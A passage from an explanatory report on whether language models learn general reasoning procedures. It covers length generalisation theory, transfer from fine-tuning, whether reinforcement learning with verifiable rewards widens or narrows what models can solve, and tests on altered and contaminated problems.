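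This matters because each small step of training has to improve the predictions a little. If a few tokens give partial information about the answer, a model can learn to use them and build on that. With the rings, its predictions stay at chance until it handles n links together in the right way. A model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 and above after more than 51 million new examples (100,000 rounds of 512). The training needed grew roughly exponentially with n, and models with 25 and 85 million weights showed the same trend.

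Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved one direction of the conjecture, that a high degree prevents learning, for a version of the task with three rings and under some technical assumptions. This is a limit of training alone, because a transformer with enough layers could follow the rings.

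The search models probably succeeded on a closely related task because their training data mixed short searches with long ones. A short search takes only one or two connections, so training can start there and the model can extend the method to longer searches. Ring problems of a given size are all equally hard, so they include no easier ones to start from.

Extra tokens alone don't remove the barrier. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to models that write intermediate text without any training on what it should contain. Training on useful steps, such as following the ring one link at a time, does help, because each step then depends on a few tokens. Pretraining on textbooks and worked solutions may be so valuable partly because they contain intermediate steps that would be very hard to learn from questions and answers alone.

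### Which procedures extend to longer inputs

A model can learn a procedure well and still fail on inputs longer than those it was trained on. To predict when this will happen, theorists write procedures in small programming languages whose operations correspond to what transformer layers do. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed one called RASP-L, which excludes operations that are hard for transformers to learn, such as arbitrary arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer tends to succeed on longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

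If no token occurs twice in a string, a program can copy it by finding the current token in the original and outputting the one after it. This works for ten tokens or ten thousand. If tokens repeat, the lookup finds several places, so the program has to keep exact track of its position. That may be why Meyer and colleagues' models failed so abruptly at copying longer random strings.

C-RASP, by Andy Yang and David Chiang, makes the idea more exact. Its programs count how many tokens so far have some property, and they add and compare these counts. To find out whether most bits are 1, a program tests whether

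c₁ > c₀,

where c₁ and c₀ are the numbers of ones and zeros. The test stays the same however long the input is. Deciding whether the number of ones is even is different. Comparisons can check whether c₁ is 0, 2, 4 and so on, but every increase in length adds new cases to the list. No single C-RASP program covers them all.

Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2024 that an idealised learner will eventually give correct answers for inputs of every length on tasks that have a C-RASP program. This learner always chooses the simplest transformer that fits the short examples, under a particular definition of simplicity. The proof does not cover real training, but in their experiments the theory predicted fairly well the tasks on which small transformers trained on short inputs would also succeed on longer ones.

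A chain of thought can make a task easier. To decide whether the number of ones is even, a model can write "even" or "odd" after each bit, so that each new word depends only on the last word and the next bit. Abbe and colleagues trained models this way, making each step depend only on the question and the latest intermediate result. Models trained on up to 30 bits then handled 50 to 55. On addition problems, the method extended from 10 digits to 18 in one format and from 4 to 26 in another. This is a real gain, but a child who understands column addition can continue past 26 digits even if the examples had only four.

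Longer chains of thought can also do harm. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan fine-tuned pretrained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, some with 32 billion weights, on more than 23 million statements of propositional logic. The models had to say whether each statement was true. One group learned to write out a proof first, while the other answered directly. Both groups trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

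Proofs helped on broad, shallow sets, which contain varied statements that take relatively few steps. Direct answers did better on narrow, deep sets. The gap was widest, at up to 50 percentage points, for statements about the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of such statements can be exponentially long, and one major way models failed was by continuing to write without reaching an answer. A direct answer needs only one word and could rest on a feature that happens to separate true statements from false ones, so a higher score for direct answers isn't evidence of better reasoning.

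Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a one-layer transformer trained from scratch to tell whether one symbol comes before another in any of several separate chains. When they doubled the number of chains, the model that answered directly fell to about a quarter accuracy at distances not seen in training, while the model that wrote out the chain was unaffected. Longer chains favoured the direct model. Doubling the network's width let it learn chains twice as long, compared with about 1.4 times as long for the model that wrote out the chain. Variety in the training data seems to favour a written procedure over a shortcut, as long as the model can keep the procedure going.

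### Reusing steps on unseen paths

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers the most encouraging theory. It covers reasoning in which the next token depends only on the last c tokens. Such reasoning can be drawn as a de Bruijn graph, where each possible run of c tokens is a point and each possible next token is an arrow to another point. A chain of thought is a path through this graph. A model that has learned all the arrows can follow paths that were not in its training data.

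A graph has far fewer arrows than paths. Imagine 30 stages with 10 points each, where every point has an arrow to each point in the next stage. There are 29 × 100 = 2,900 arrows but 10^30 paths. Nadgir and colleagues proved that if the training paths are a uniform random sample, the expected number needed to cover a share 1 − ε of all paths is at most

(number of arrows) / ε,

where a path counts as covered once each of its arrows has appeared somewhere in the sample. For 95% of the paths in this example, that is at most 58,000 samples. Arrows that are still missing after so many samples are mostly rare ones, which few paths use.

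Small transformers behaved much as the theorem suggests. The number of samples they needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows. In some cases they learned more than 95% of the paths after training on a fraction as small as 10^(−11) of them, though by a lenient standard: a path counted as learned if the model gave it at least a tenth of its correct probability. Models can also learn long paths from short ones. With c = 4 and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the theory allows graphs in which the paths of length 9 together contain every arrow, but the longest path has length at least 188.

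If language models reason this way, having seen only a tiny share of all arguments does not stop them from producing the rest. However, the arrows have to be visible in the text. When the researchers disguised the same graph by renaming the tokens differently in each block of text, the models needed many more examples. They learned the disguised arrows separately in each block and did not learn the simple structure underneath.

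Nadgir and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, to solve equations. The version that wrote out the current equation after every operation got 97.3% right. The version that wrote only the operations got 58.7%, slightly better than the 56.4% of a model that answered directly. The written equation contains everything the model needs for the next step, but accuracy still fell considerably on equations that needed more than 12 operations, the maximum in training. The model that wrote every equation was also more fragile when the experimenters inserted a random operation. It often carried the error forward, whereas the one that wrote only operations more often reached the right answer through wrong steps.

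### From puzzles to other subjects

If training on one kind of problem improves reasoning about another, the model must be using something more general than the examples. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested for this transfer in two pretrained models with 8 billion weights each. They trained the models on about 16,000 abstract questions that required no knowledge of the world, with solutions written by larger models. For deduction, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a formula. For induction, it had to give the next number in a sequence. For abduction, it had to work backwards from a goal to the facts that could explain it.

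The tests included detective stories and claims from Wikipedia and Twitter. The largest gain was 14.6 percentage points, but that is the best of 320 results from 64 trained models on five tests. Of the 64 models, 50 improved at choosing the most likely explanation for a situation, but only 18 improved at telling good reasons from similar bad ones. Training on deduction transferred best on average, even to the detective stories, which seem to call for abduction.

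The models with the best averages were trained on solutions from a Llama model that itself solved just 33% of the deduction questions, and Cao and colleagues didn't remove its wrong solutions. The trained models therefore can't have learned a reliable method for solving the formulas. They may have learned habits such as checking each premise, or just a better way of setting out an answer.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (supervised fine-tuning), Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence because they varied one factor at a time. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects. They also tried Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights.

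| Fine-tuning data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with full working | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same questions, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown with full working | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

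Countdown contains no science, so it can't have taught the model any. More plausibly, the model had already acquired the knowledge and many of the procedures in pretraining, and the worked examples made it try several approaches and check the results. If so, part of the original gap was a limit of sampling. This also fits the poor results from human solutions, which often skip steps a model could imitate.

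The length of training also affects the conclusion. After one pass through the mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B was better at mathematics but had improved little in other subjects and was worse on some tests. After eight passes, it had improved in every subject in the table. Its scores on several tests fell before they rose, so researchers who stopped early would have concluded that reasoning doesn't transfer.

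### From small models to large ones

The failures of small models might disappear in larger ones. Ren and colleagues gave the same mathematics problems to models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The smallest gained little or nothing on any test and tended to produce long answers without the useful habits. The gains grew with size, so testing only the smallest model would have led to the wrong conclusion about a model eight times as large. The largest current models have more than 16,000 times as many weights as the largest search model. Saparov and colleagues allow that the ability to search may emerge at much larger scales, though they suggest in their abstract that scaling will not produce it.

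On competition mathematics, training on Countdown raised the score of InternLM2.5-20B, an older model with 20 billion weights, only from 1.7% to 2.3%. This model is larger than Qwen3-14B but was weaker to begin with. What a model learned in pretraining seems to matter more than its size, and a model trained from scratch on strings of letters has learned only from those strings.

For the same reason, the letter experiments are a poor test of scaling. Zhao and colleagues increased the number of weights almost 50,000-fold, from 62,000 to 3 billion, but kept the same few operations. The narrowness claim is about models that grow in both weights and data. A larger network that sees the same narrow examples has no more evidence against a shortcut than a smaller one. Their strongest evidence about real language models is that LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B got 8.5% and 0.01% right on the missing combination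 after fine-tuning on the letter tasks, so pretraining evidently didn't prevent this failure. But the fine-tuning data contained the same shortcut. The result therefore shows how easily narrow training can produce narrow behaviour in a capable model, but it doesn't show what the model could do before fine-tuning.

The successes of small models are not safe to extrapolate either. The search model needed hundreds of millions of examples in which long searches were as common as short ones, and ordinary text is unlikely to be that balanced. The theorem about arrows assumes that every path is equally likely to appear in training. In real text some steps are extremely rare, and the step that a new argument requires may never appear in a model's training data.

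Some evidence suggests that large models reason in local steps. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B see only the question and their most recent tokens, in a window about a tenth as long as the average chain of thought. Both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on school mathematics and 80% on harder competition problems. On graduate-level science, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%. So most steps in these solutions depend on little of the earlier reasoning, as the theory requires. The experiment can't show whether the models learned the steps in the way the theory describes.

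Developers can create balanced training data for any task they can generate automatically, as the search researchers did, and a large model can then learn many such tasks, so small-scale successes have some relevance to large models. Generated data doesn't help with kinds of problems that nobody has thought to generate, unless the procedures a model learns transfer to them. So far, the best evidence for transfer comes from models that had already been trained on a lot of text about the subjects they were tested on.

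## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning or narrows it

Developers turn base models into reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the final answer of each attempt is correct. Scores in mathematics and programming usually rise a lot, but researchers disagree about why. RLVR might teach the model procedures it didn't learn in pretraining, or it might only make the model use procedures it already had. In the second case, the base model scored poorly because it rarely sampled those procedures. Some experiments suggest that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

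### Learning from successful attempts

In GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of G answers to the same problem, often eight. The checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then calculates the advantage of each answer,

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and adjusts the weights to make the tokens of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and that of each wrong answer is about −0.4. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets a stronger push than a common one.

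If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem has no effect on the weights, even if some answers were nearly right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often on the problems a model would have to learn from to extend its range. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all G answers in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, which is 99.2% for p = 0.001 and G = 8.

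A model can still learn from a problem it hasn't fully solved if the checker awards partial credit. In *Scaling Up RL*, for example, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reward a program for the share of tests it passes. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, training on easier ones can also improve or worsen its performance on problems it has never solved.

### Counting problems solved in k attempts

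An average score can't distinguish new procedures from more frequent use of old ones. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model is right with probability p each time, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n answers, with n at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives too low a result on average. The standard estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2021, avoids this bias:

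1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers out of ten, for example, C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) is 56/252, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

Training can improve a model's score with one sample per problem (k = 1) and lower it at large k. A base model that is right once in 1,000 tries solves a problem within 1,000 samples about 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance per try on half the problems in a test and a 0.1% chance on the other half. If training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, the expected share of problems solved rises from about 10% to 40% at k = 1 but falls from about 82% to 50% at k = 1,000.

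| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good at the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the nineteenth.

### When the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The starting models were base models, except on programming problems and problems with images, where they had already had some other training. The RLVR-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models caught up and usually passed them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model was about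 nine points ahead at k = 128.

They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through its training. On 821 competition problems that were not in the training set, it scored as follows.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a Qwen base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed on four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of current RLVR models stays within the bounds of the base model.

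Part of the explanation may be how few attempts each problem gets during training. In the run above, each step used 128 of the 2,000 training problems, with eight answers to each, or about 230 attempts per problem over 450 steps. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, and that rate stays the same, there is a 79% chance that it never solves the problem during training.

Some of their results were milder. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms, three of the resulting models beat the base model at k = 256 on the 821 problems, by at most 0.6 points. On MATH500, an easier test, all six did. So moderate training hardly reduced the range of problems the models could solve, and the clear decline came with longer training on the same 2,000 problems.

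### Lucky guesses and other objections

The first objection is that a model can get the right answer by luck if it has many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six such problems, not counting an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The programming results show the same pattern, and luck is less likely to explain them because a program that passes all its tests is rarely a lucky guess.

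Even so, the checks may have been too lenient. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model uses 1,924 as the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900, instead of 2,024. It then uses 805 as the sum of 437 and 468, instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The model set up the correct equation, so it wasn't purely guessing, but its solution is invalid.

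A second objection is that the result depends on the largest k tested. Yue and colleagues keep k to a realistic number of attempts, since even random typing would succeed eventually. But a model that fails 1,024 times may still have a success rate of one in 10,000, so a problem that seems outside its range may just be one it rarely solves. Each curve is also noisy at its right-hand end, where n equals k. The estimator then has only one set of answers and records only whether any of them was correct. On a test of 30 problems, one lucky answer can move the score by 3.3 points.

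The third objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model. When they increased the number of answers sampled per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

### Training for longer

*ProRL* (2025), the best-known reply, shares many of its NVIDIA authors with *Scaling Up RL*. It reports that, after prolonged training, a model with 1.5 billion weights did better than its starting model across a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every time.

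Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from a frozen reference copy of itself. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this penalty grows until it outweighs the reward, so ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps. *ProRL* addresses this by periodically replacing the reference copy with a recent version of the model. But the replacement can't fully explain why its results differ from those of Yue and colleagues, who left the penalty out of their main runs and still saw pass@256 fall.

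The variety of the training problems may matter more. *Scaling Up RL* used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on the puzzles, but part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. On some harder puzzle categories, the model often made no meaningful progress. The scores are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the model can solve a wider range of problems. The starting model had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

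Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, does extend the model's range. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a distilled model with 7 billion weights scored well above its base model at every k. A model of that size can therefore hold more procedures than RLVR brought out, which suggests that the limit comes from the training.

### New combinations of known skills

Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model invented functions that change strings of letters, then used RLVR to train it on problems that apply two of the functions in a row. The model learned to solve new pairs, and also longer chains than any in its training.

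*OMEGA* (2025) found nearly the opposite. Its models practised mathematical skills separately and often exceeded 69% accuracy on them, but almost always failed when a solution needed two skills together. The two results are compatible if models also have to practise combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

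When a problem needed a completely new strategy, accuracy in *OMEGA* stayed near zero in most settings. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this more closely in a model with 1.5 billion weights, using arithmetic with 11 numbers that had arbitrary names. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The first kind is easiest to solve forwards and the second backwards, by undoing each operation. Before RLVR, the researchers fine-tuned versions of the model on only forward solutions, only backward solutions, or a random mixture.

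All three versions solved about 80% of the short problems. After RLVR on longer problems, the version that knew both strategies reached at least 95% by learning which one to use for each problem. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, and neither discovered the strategy it lacked. We should expect this from the algorithm, because a strategy that never appears in a model's attempts can't earn a reward.

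Krishnamurthy and colleagues did find that RLVR improved known strategies when the problems were harder than those in the earlier fine-tuning, and they count better chaining of steps as one such improvement. Whether that is a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, since RLVR can help a model reach new solutions by combining steps it already knows.

### Help at the edge of a model's range

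Cai and colleagues tried to get around the problem of groups with no correct answer. They first tested which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. They then gave it a teacher's solutions to ten problems near the edge of that range and ten just beyond it. Next, they applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

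The teacher's solutions add a little distillation, so this isn't a test of RLVR alone. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B got 20% of MATH500 right on the first attempt, while another group measured 76% for its base version. Some of the gain could come from fixing unfinished or badly formatted answers, if those were common. The paper's counts also don't match its percentages. For one model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86. The idea is sensible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

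### Why rare solutions disappear

The lack of a signal explains why RLVR rarely finds new solutions, but not why it loses old ones. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, starts from what ideal training would do. With unlimited samples, a standard form of RLVR would change a success rate of p to

p × e^β / (p × e^β + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. This is higher than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. With e^β = 100, for example, a rate of 0.1% becomes 9%. Ideal training would therefore never lose a rare solution.

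In practice, training uses small groups of answers, which hardly ever include a rare solution. Training on easier problems also makes the model more likely to use its usual approaches, and because the model uses the same weights for all problems, the rare approach can become even rarer. Zhou calls this an absence of evidence, because the algorithm never rewards the wrong approach on the harder problem itself.

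If this is right, the losses should be concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves, roughly between once in 500 and once in 10 tries. Zhou reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping the model close to its base version on risky problems preserved most of the rare solutions and raised pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%.

The figures need independent confirmation. The paper reports an average of 654 lost problems in the risky group but 201 across all groups combined. These numbers can't both be right if they measure the same thing. Its scores for the base model and for one training run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so the paper may not be a separate replication. The argument about small groups doesn't depend on these figures.

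### A few decisions in a long answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured which of a trained model's token choices account for its better scores. They ran a base model with 4 billion weights alongside its RLVR-trained version on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and the base model's token everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. This increase is about 90% of the gain from RLVR.

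The trained model usually began with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Imitating the trained model's other common phrases lowered the base model's score. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the base model's score fell to 4.5%. The benefit therefore seems to come from choosing well at particular points in the reasoning.

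Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that RLVR only makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. They used a sampling method that aims to raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another would become 16 times as likely. This recovered 18 to 27% of the gain from RLVR in three models on MATH500, but gave no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. In these tests at least, RLVR did more than sharpen the base model's existing probabilities.

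A few decisions can separate an easy problem from a practically impossible one. A token that isn't the base model's first choice has at most a 50% chance of being sampled. If a solution depends on ten such choices, the base model will make all of them at most about once in 1,000 tries, so a large sample may well include the solution. If it depends on thirty, the chance is at most about one in a billion. If RLVR made these choices reliable, it would look like better sampling in the first case and a new ability in the second, even though the training did the same thing in both. Most of the borrowed tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiment only changed the wording, so the number of decisive ones is unknown.

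This also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. For two problems, they found that the base model gave the trained model's answers a high average probability per token, and concluded that the base model could have produced those answers itself. But if thirty tokens in a 6,000-token answer have a probability of 1% instead of the 90% they would need, the geometric mean probability per token falls by only about 2%, while the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of more than 10^58.

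Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internal states of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights that learned tic-tac-toe through RLVR. The models became much better at choosing the best move, but their internal states contained no new information about concepts such as symmetry. Information about whose turn it was and how far the game had gone became more prominent at some layers and less prominent at others. When boards were rotations or reflections of each other, the best model chose matching moves only a little more than half the time. Models this small may have little to draw on, so this is weak evidence about large ones, but it shows that RLVR can greatly improve play without teaching symmetry, which a human player would find obvious.

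### A good strategy that disappears

A model can also learn a good strategy through RLVR and then abandon it on unfamiliar problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's code and an output, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. Suppose, for example, that the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 314. Working backwards shows that the first digit was 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and the third 4 or 9, while trying whole inputs may mean checking hundreds of the 1,000 possibilities.

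The model learned to work backwards. On new functions of the familiar kind, it worked backwards in 85% of its answers and reached about 90% accuracy. When the outputs were longer, or when the function changed the string's length, it worked backwards less than half the time and often tried inputs until it ran out of tokens. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the functions that changed the length.

Pang and Wang improved the model by adding training problems with only one correct input, even though these were not clearly harder and looked less like the test problems. In-distribution accuracy stayed about the same, but the model worked backwards almost twice as often on unfamiliar problems and solved many more of them. Their explanation is that guessing works less often when there is only one right answer, so the reward more clearly favours working backwards. A model trained on three one-answer problems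 for every original one worked backwards most often but made more mistakes in carrying out the steps.

The model may have failed because it hadn't learned the strategy in general, but it also showed signs of a habit. Pang and Wang used the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning to predict, better than chance, which strategy it would use. It was apparently leaning towards one before it had analysed the function.

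### From these models to the largest ones

None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and most used 8 billion or fewer. The largest current models have more than 30 times as many weights as the largest one tested. The training runs were small too. *Scaling Up RL* used about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs, and Zhou's runs stopped after 1,000 updates.

The basic mechanism should apply at any model size, since a group of answers with no correct one gives no signal. But which problems produce such groups depends heavily on the strength of the base model. If a weaker base model solves a problem 0.1% of the time and a stronger one solves it 5% of the time, the chance that a group of eight answers contains a correct one rises from 0.8% to 34%. The same algorithm can then learn from problems that rarely gave the weaker model any signal. Developers can also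 train on more varied problems and sample more answers to each. They can distil what one model has learned into the next, which gives the next round of RLVR a better starting point. The base model that supposedly sets the bounds can therefore change between rounds.

For these reasons, the decline that Yue and colleagues measured is good evidence about fairly short training on narrow data, but poor evidence of a ceiling for frontier systems. Testing for a ceiling would require sampling a frontier base model many thousands of times on problems that its version trained with reinforcement learning solves. Even that might not be enough for the hardest problems. If the unit distance proof needed dozens of unlikely choices, for example, no practical number of samples would show whether the base model could have found it.

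### Fewer different answers

Training can reduce the variety of a model's responses even when it improves them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training cut the average number of different openings among 16 responses to a problem from 15.6 to 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Much of the lost variety was therefore in how the responses began, so counting openings alone would exaggerate the narrowing.

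Less variety makes extra attempts less useful, but better reasoning doesn't seem to require losing variety. The mixture of the two models kept much of the variety and did best at large k.

| AIME problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

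The mixture's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model might be chance. Choosing between the two models at random for each whole answer, which Zhang and colleagues also tried, gave no such advantage. The trained model's choices apparently helped most when surrounded by the base model's more varied text.

Models from different companies can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. The answers fell into two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Similar training texts and methods could cause this, as could training on other models' output.

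Such similarity matters for problem solving if it extends to methods. Suppose that five models each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. If their successes are independent, at least one succeeds 41% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, asking five models is no better than asking one. But metaphors are weak evidence about methods. Two models that both write about rivers might still prove a theorem in different ways, and good models ought to agree on a problem with one right answer. Comparing their proofs or their failures would be more informative. For open-ended questions, it would also help to know how much the answers of 1,250 people vary.

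### A habit or an inability

If a model's behavior is only a habit, a different prompt or way of sampling should be able to undo it. The base model's usual way of starting an AIME solution was partly a habit, since forcing one word improved its score. The trained model's smaller range at large k is harder to undo. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of its sampling until its output was as varied as the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems. Zhang and colleagues also tried several settings, but none did as well as their mixture.

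That doesn't prove an inability, because randomness makes every unlikely token more likely, useful or not, whereas a hint can favour one particular approach. If training has cut the probability of an approach from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, more samples won't bring it back, but a prompt that names the approach might. If the model still can't carry out the approach when told to use it, the problem isn't just that it rarely tries it. Similarly, Pang and Wang restored their model's better strategy by training it on further problems, which could have either revived the strategy or taught a more general version of it. Telling the original model to work backwards from the output would help show which happened.

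## How models do on altered and unfamiliar problems

A model may have seen the test problems, or close copies of them, in training. Researchers call this contamination, and a high score may then reflect memory. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible case from the AIME competition. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, but models did worse. The human results suggest that the 2025 problems may have been easier, and the 2024 problems had been online for a year longer.

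Testers try to get around contamination by changing the names and numbers in a known problem, which leaves the method of solving it the same. They can also change the problem's rules so that the usual method gives a wrong answer, or invent a kind of problem that no training data should contain.

### New numbers and new rules

In 2024, researchers at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a widely used test, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most models did worse on these versions, called GSM-Symbolic, than on the originals. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy more than changing the numbers did. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy on problems with irrelevant remarks fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by more than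 17 for o1-preview.

Memory explains only part of this. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder for any solver. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using all of them is usually a good habit. Children have this habit too. When French researchers asked pupils the age of a captain with 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, many added the numbers and answered 36.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks with changed rules. They asked the models to add in base nine, for example, where 46 + 35 is 82 because you carry at nine. They also swapped the starting squares of chess pieces and numbered the items of Python lists from one instead of zero. The models often did better than chance under the new rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones. They had evidently learned something general, along with habits that work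 only under the usual rules.

A recent version of this test uses programming languages. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning …”* (2026) describes how Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues gave 11 models formal rules that swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, such as plus and minus. Under these rules, a program that sets x to 7 + 2 and then y to x − 3 ends with x = 5 and y = 8, instead of 9 and 6. Another variant replaced the operation symbols with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that rarely appears in training data. These characters don't carry the old meanings, so comparing the two variants can show whether a model has trouble suppressing a habit or following unfamiliar rules at all.

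The models had to predict a program's final state, which rule applied at a given point, and every step of the program's run. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did all three reliably, but even it failed on programs with complicated structures such as nested loops. CosmicAI concludes that the ability is rare and the problem is largely unsolved.

A low error rate could explain the failures on complicated programs. Human programmers would make errors too, so a human baseline would help. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and the result may not hold for the models of late 2026. Gemini's success on simpler programs suggests that the other models failed on them because of their training rather than the transformer architecture.

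### Apple's four puzzles

A fierce dispute about altered problems began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, another Apple paper. Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems they could make gradually harder without changing the rules, with solutions that a program could check move by move.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then put the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves M therefore satisfies

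M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1.

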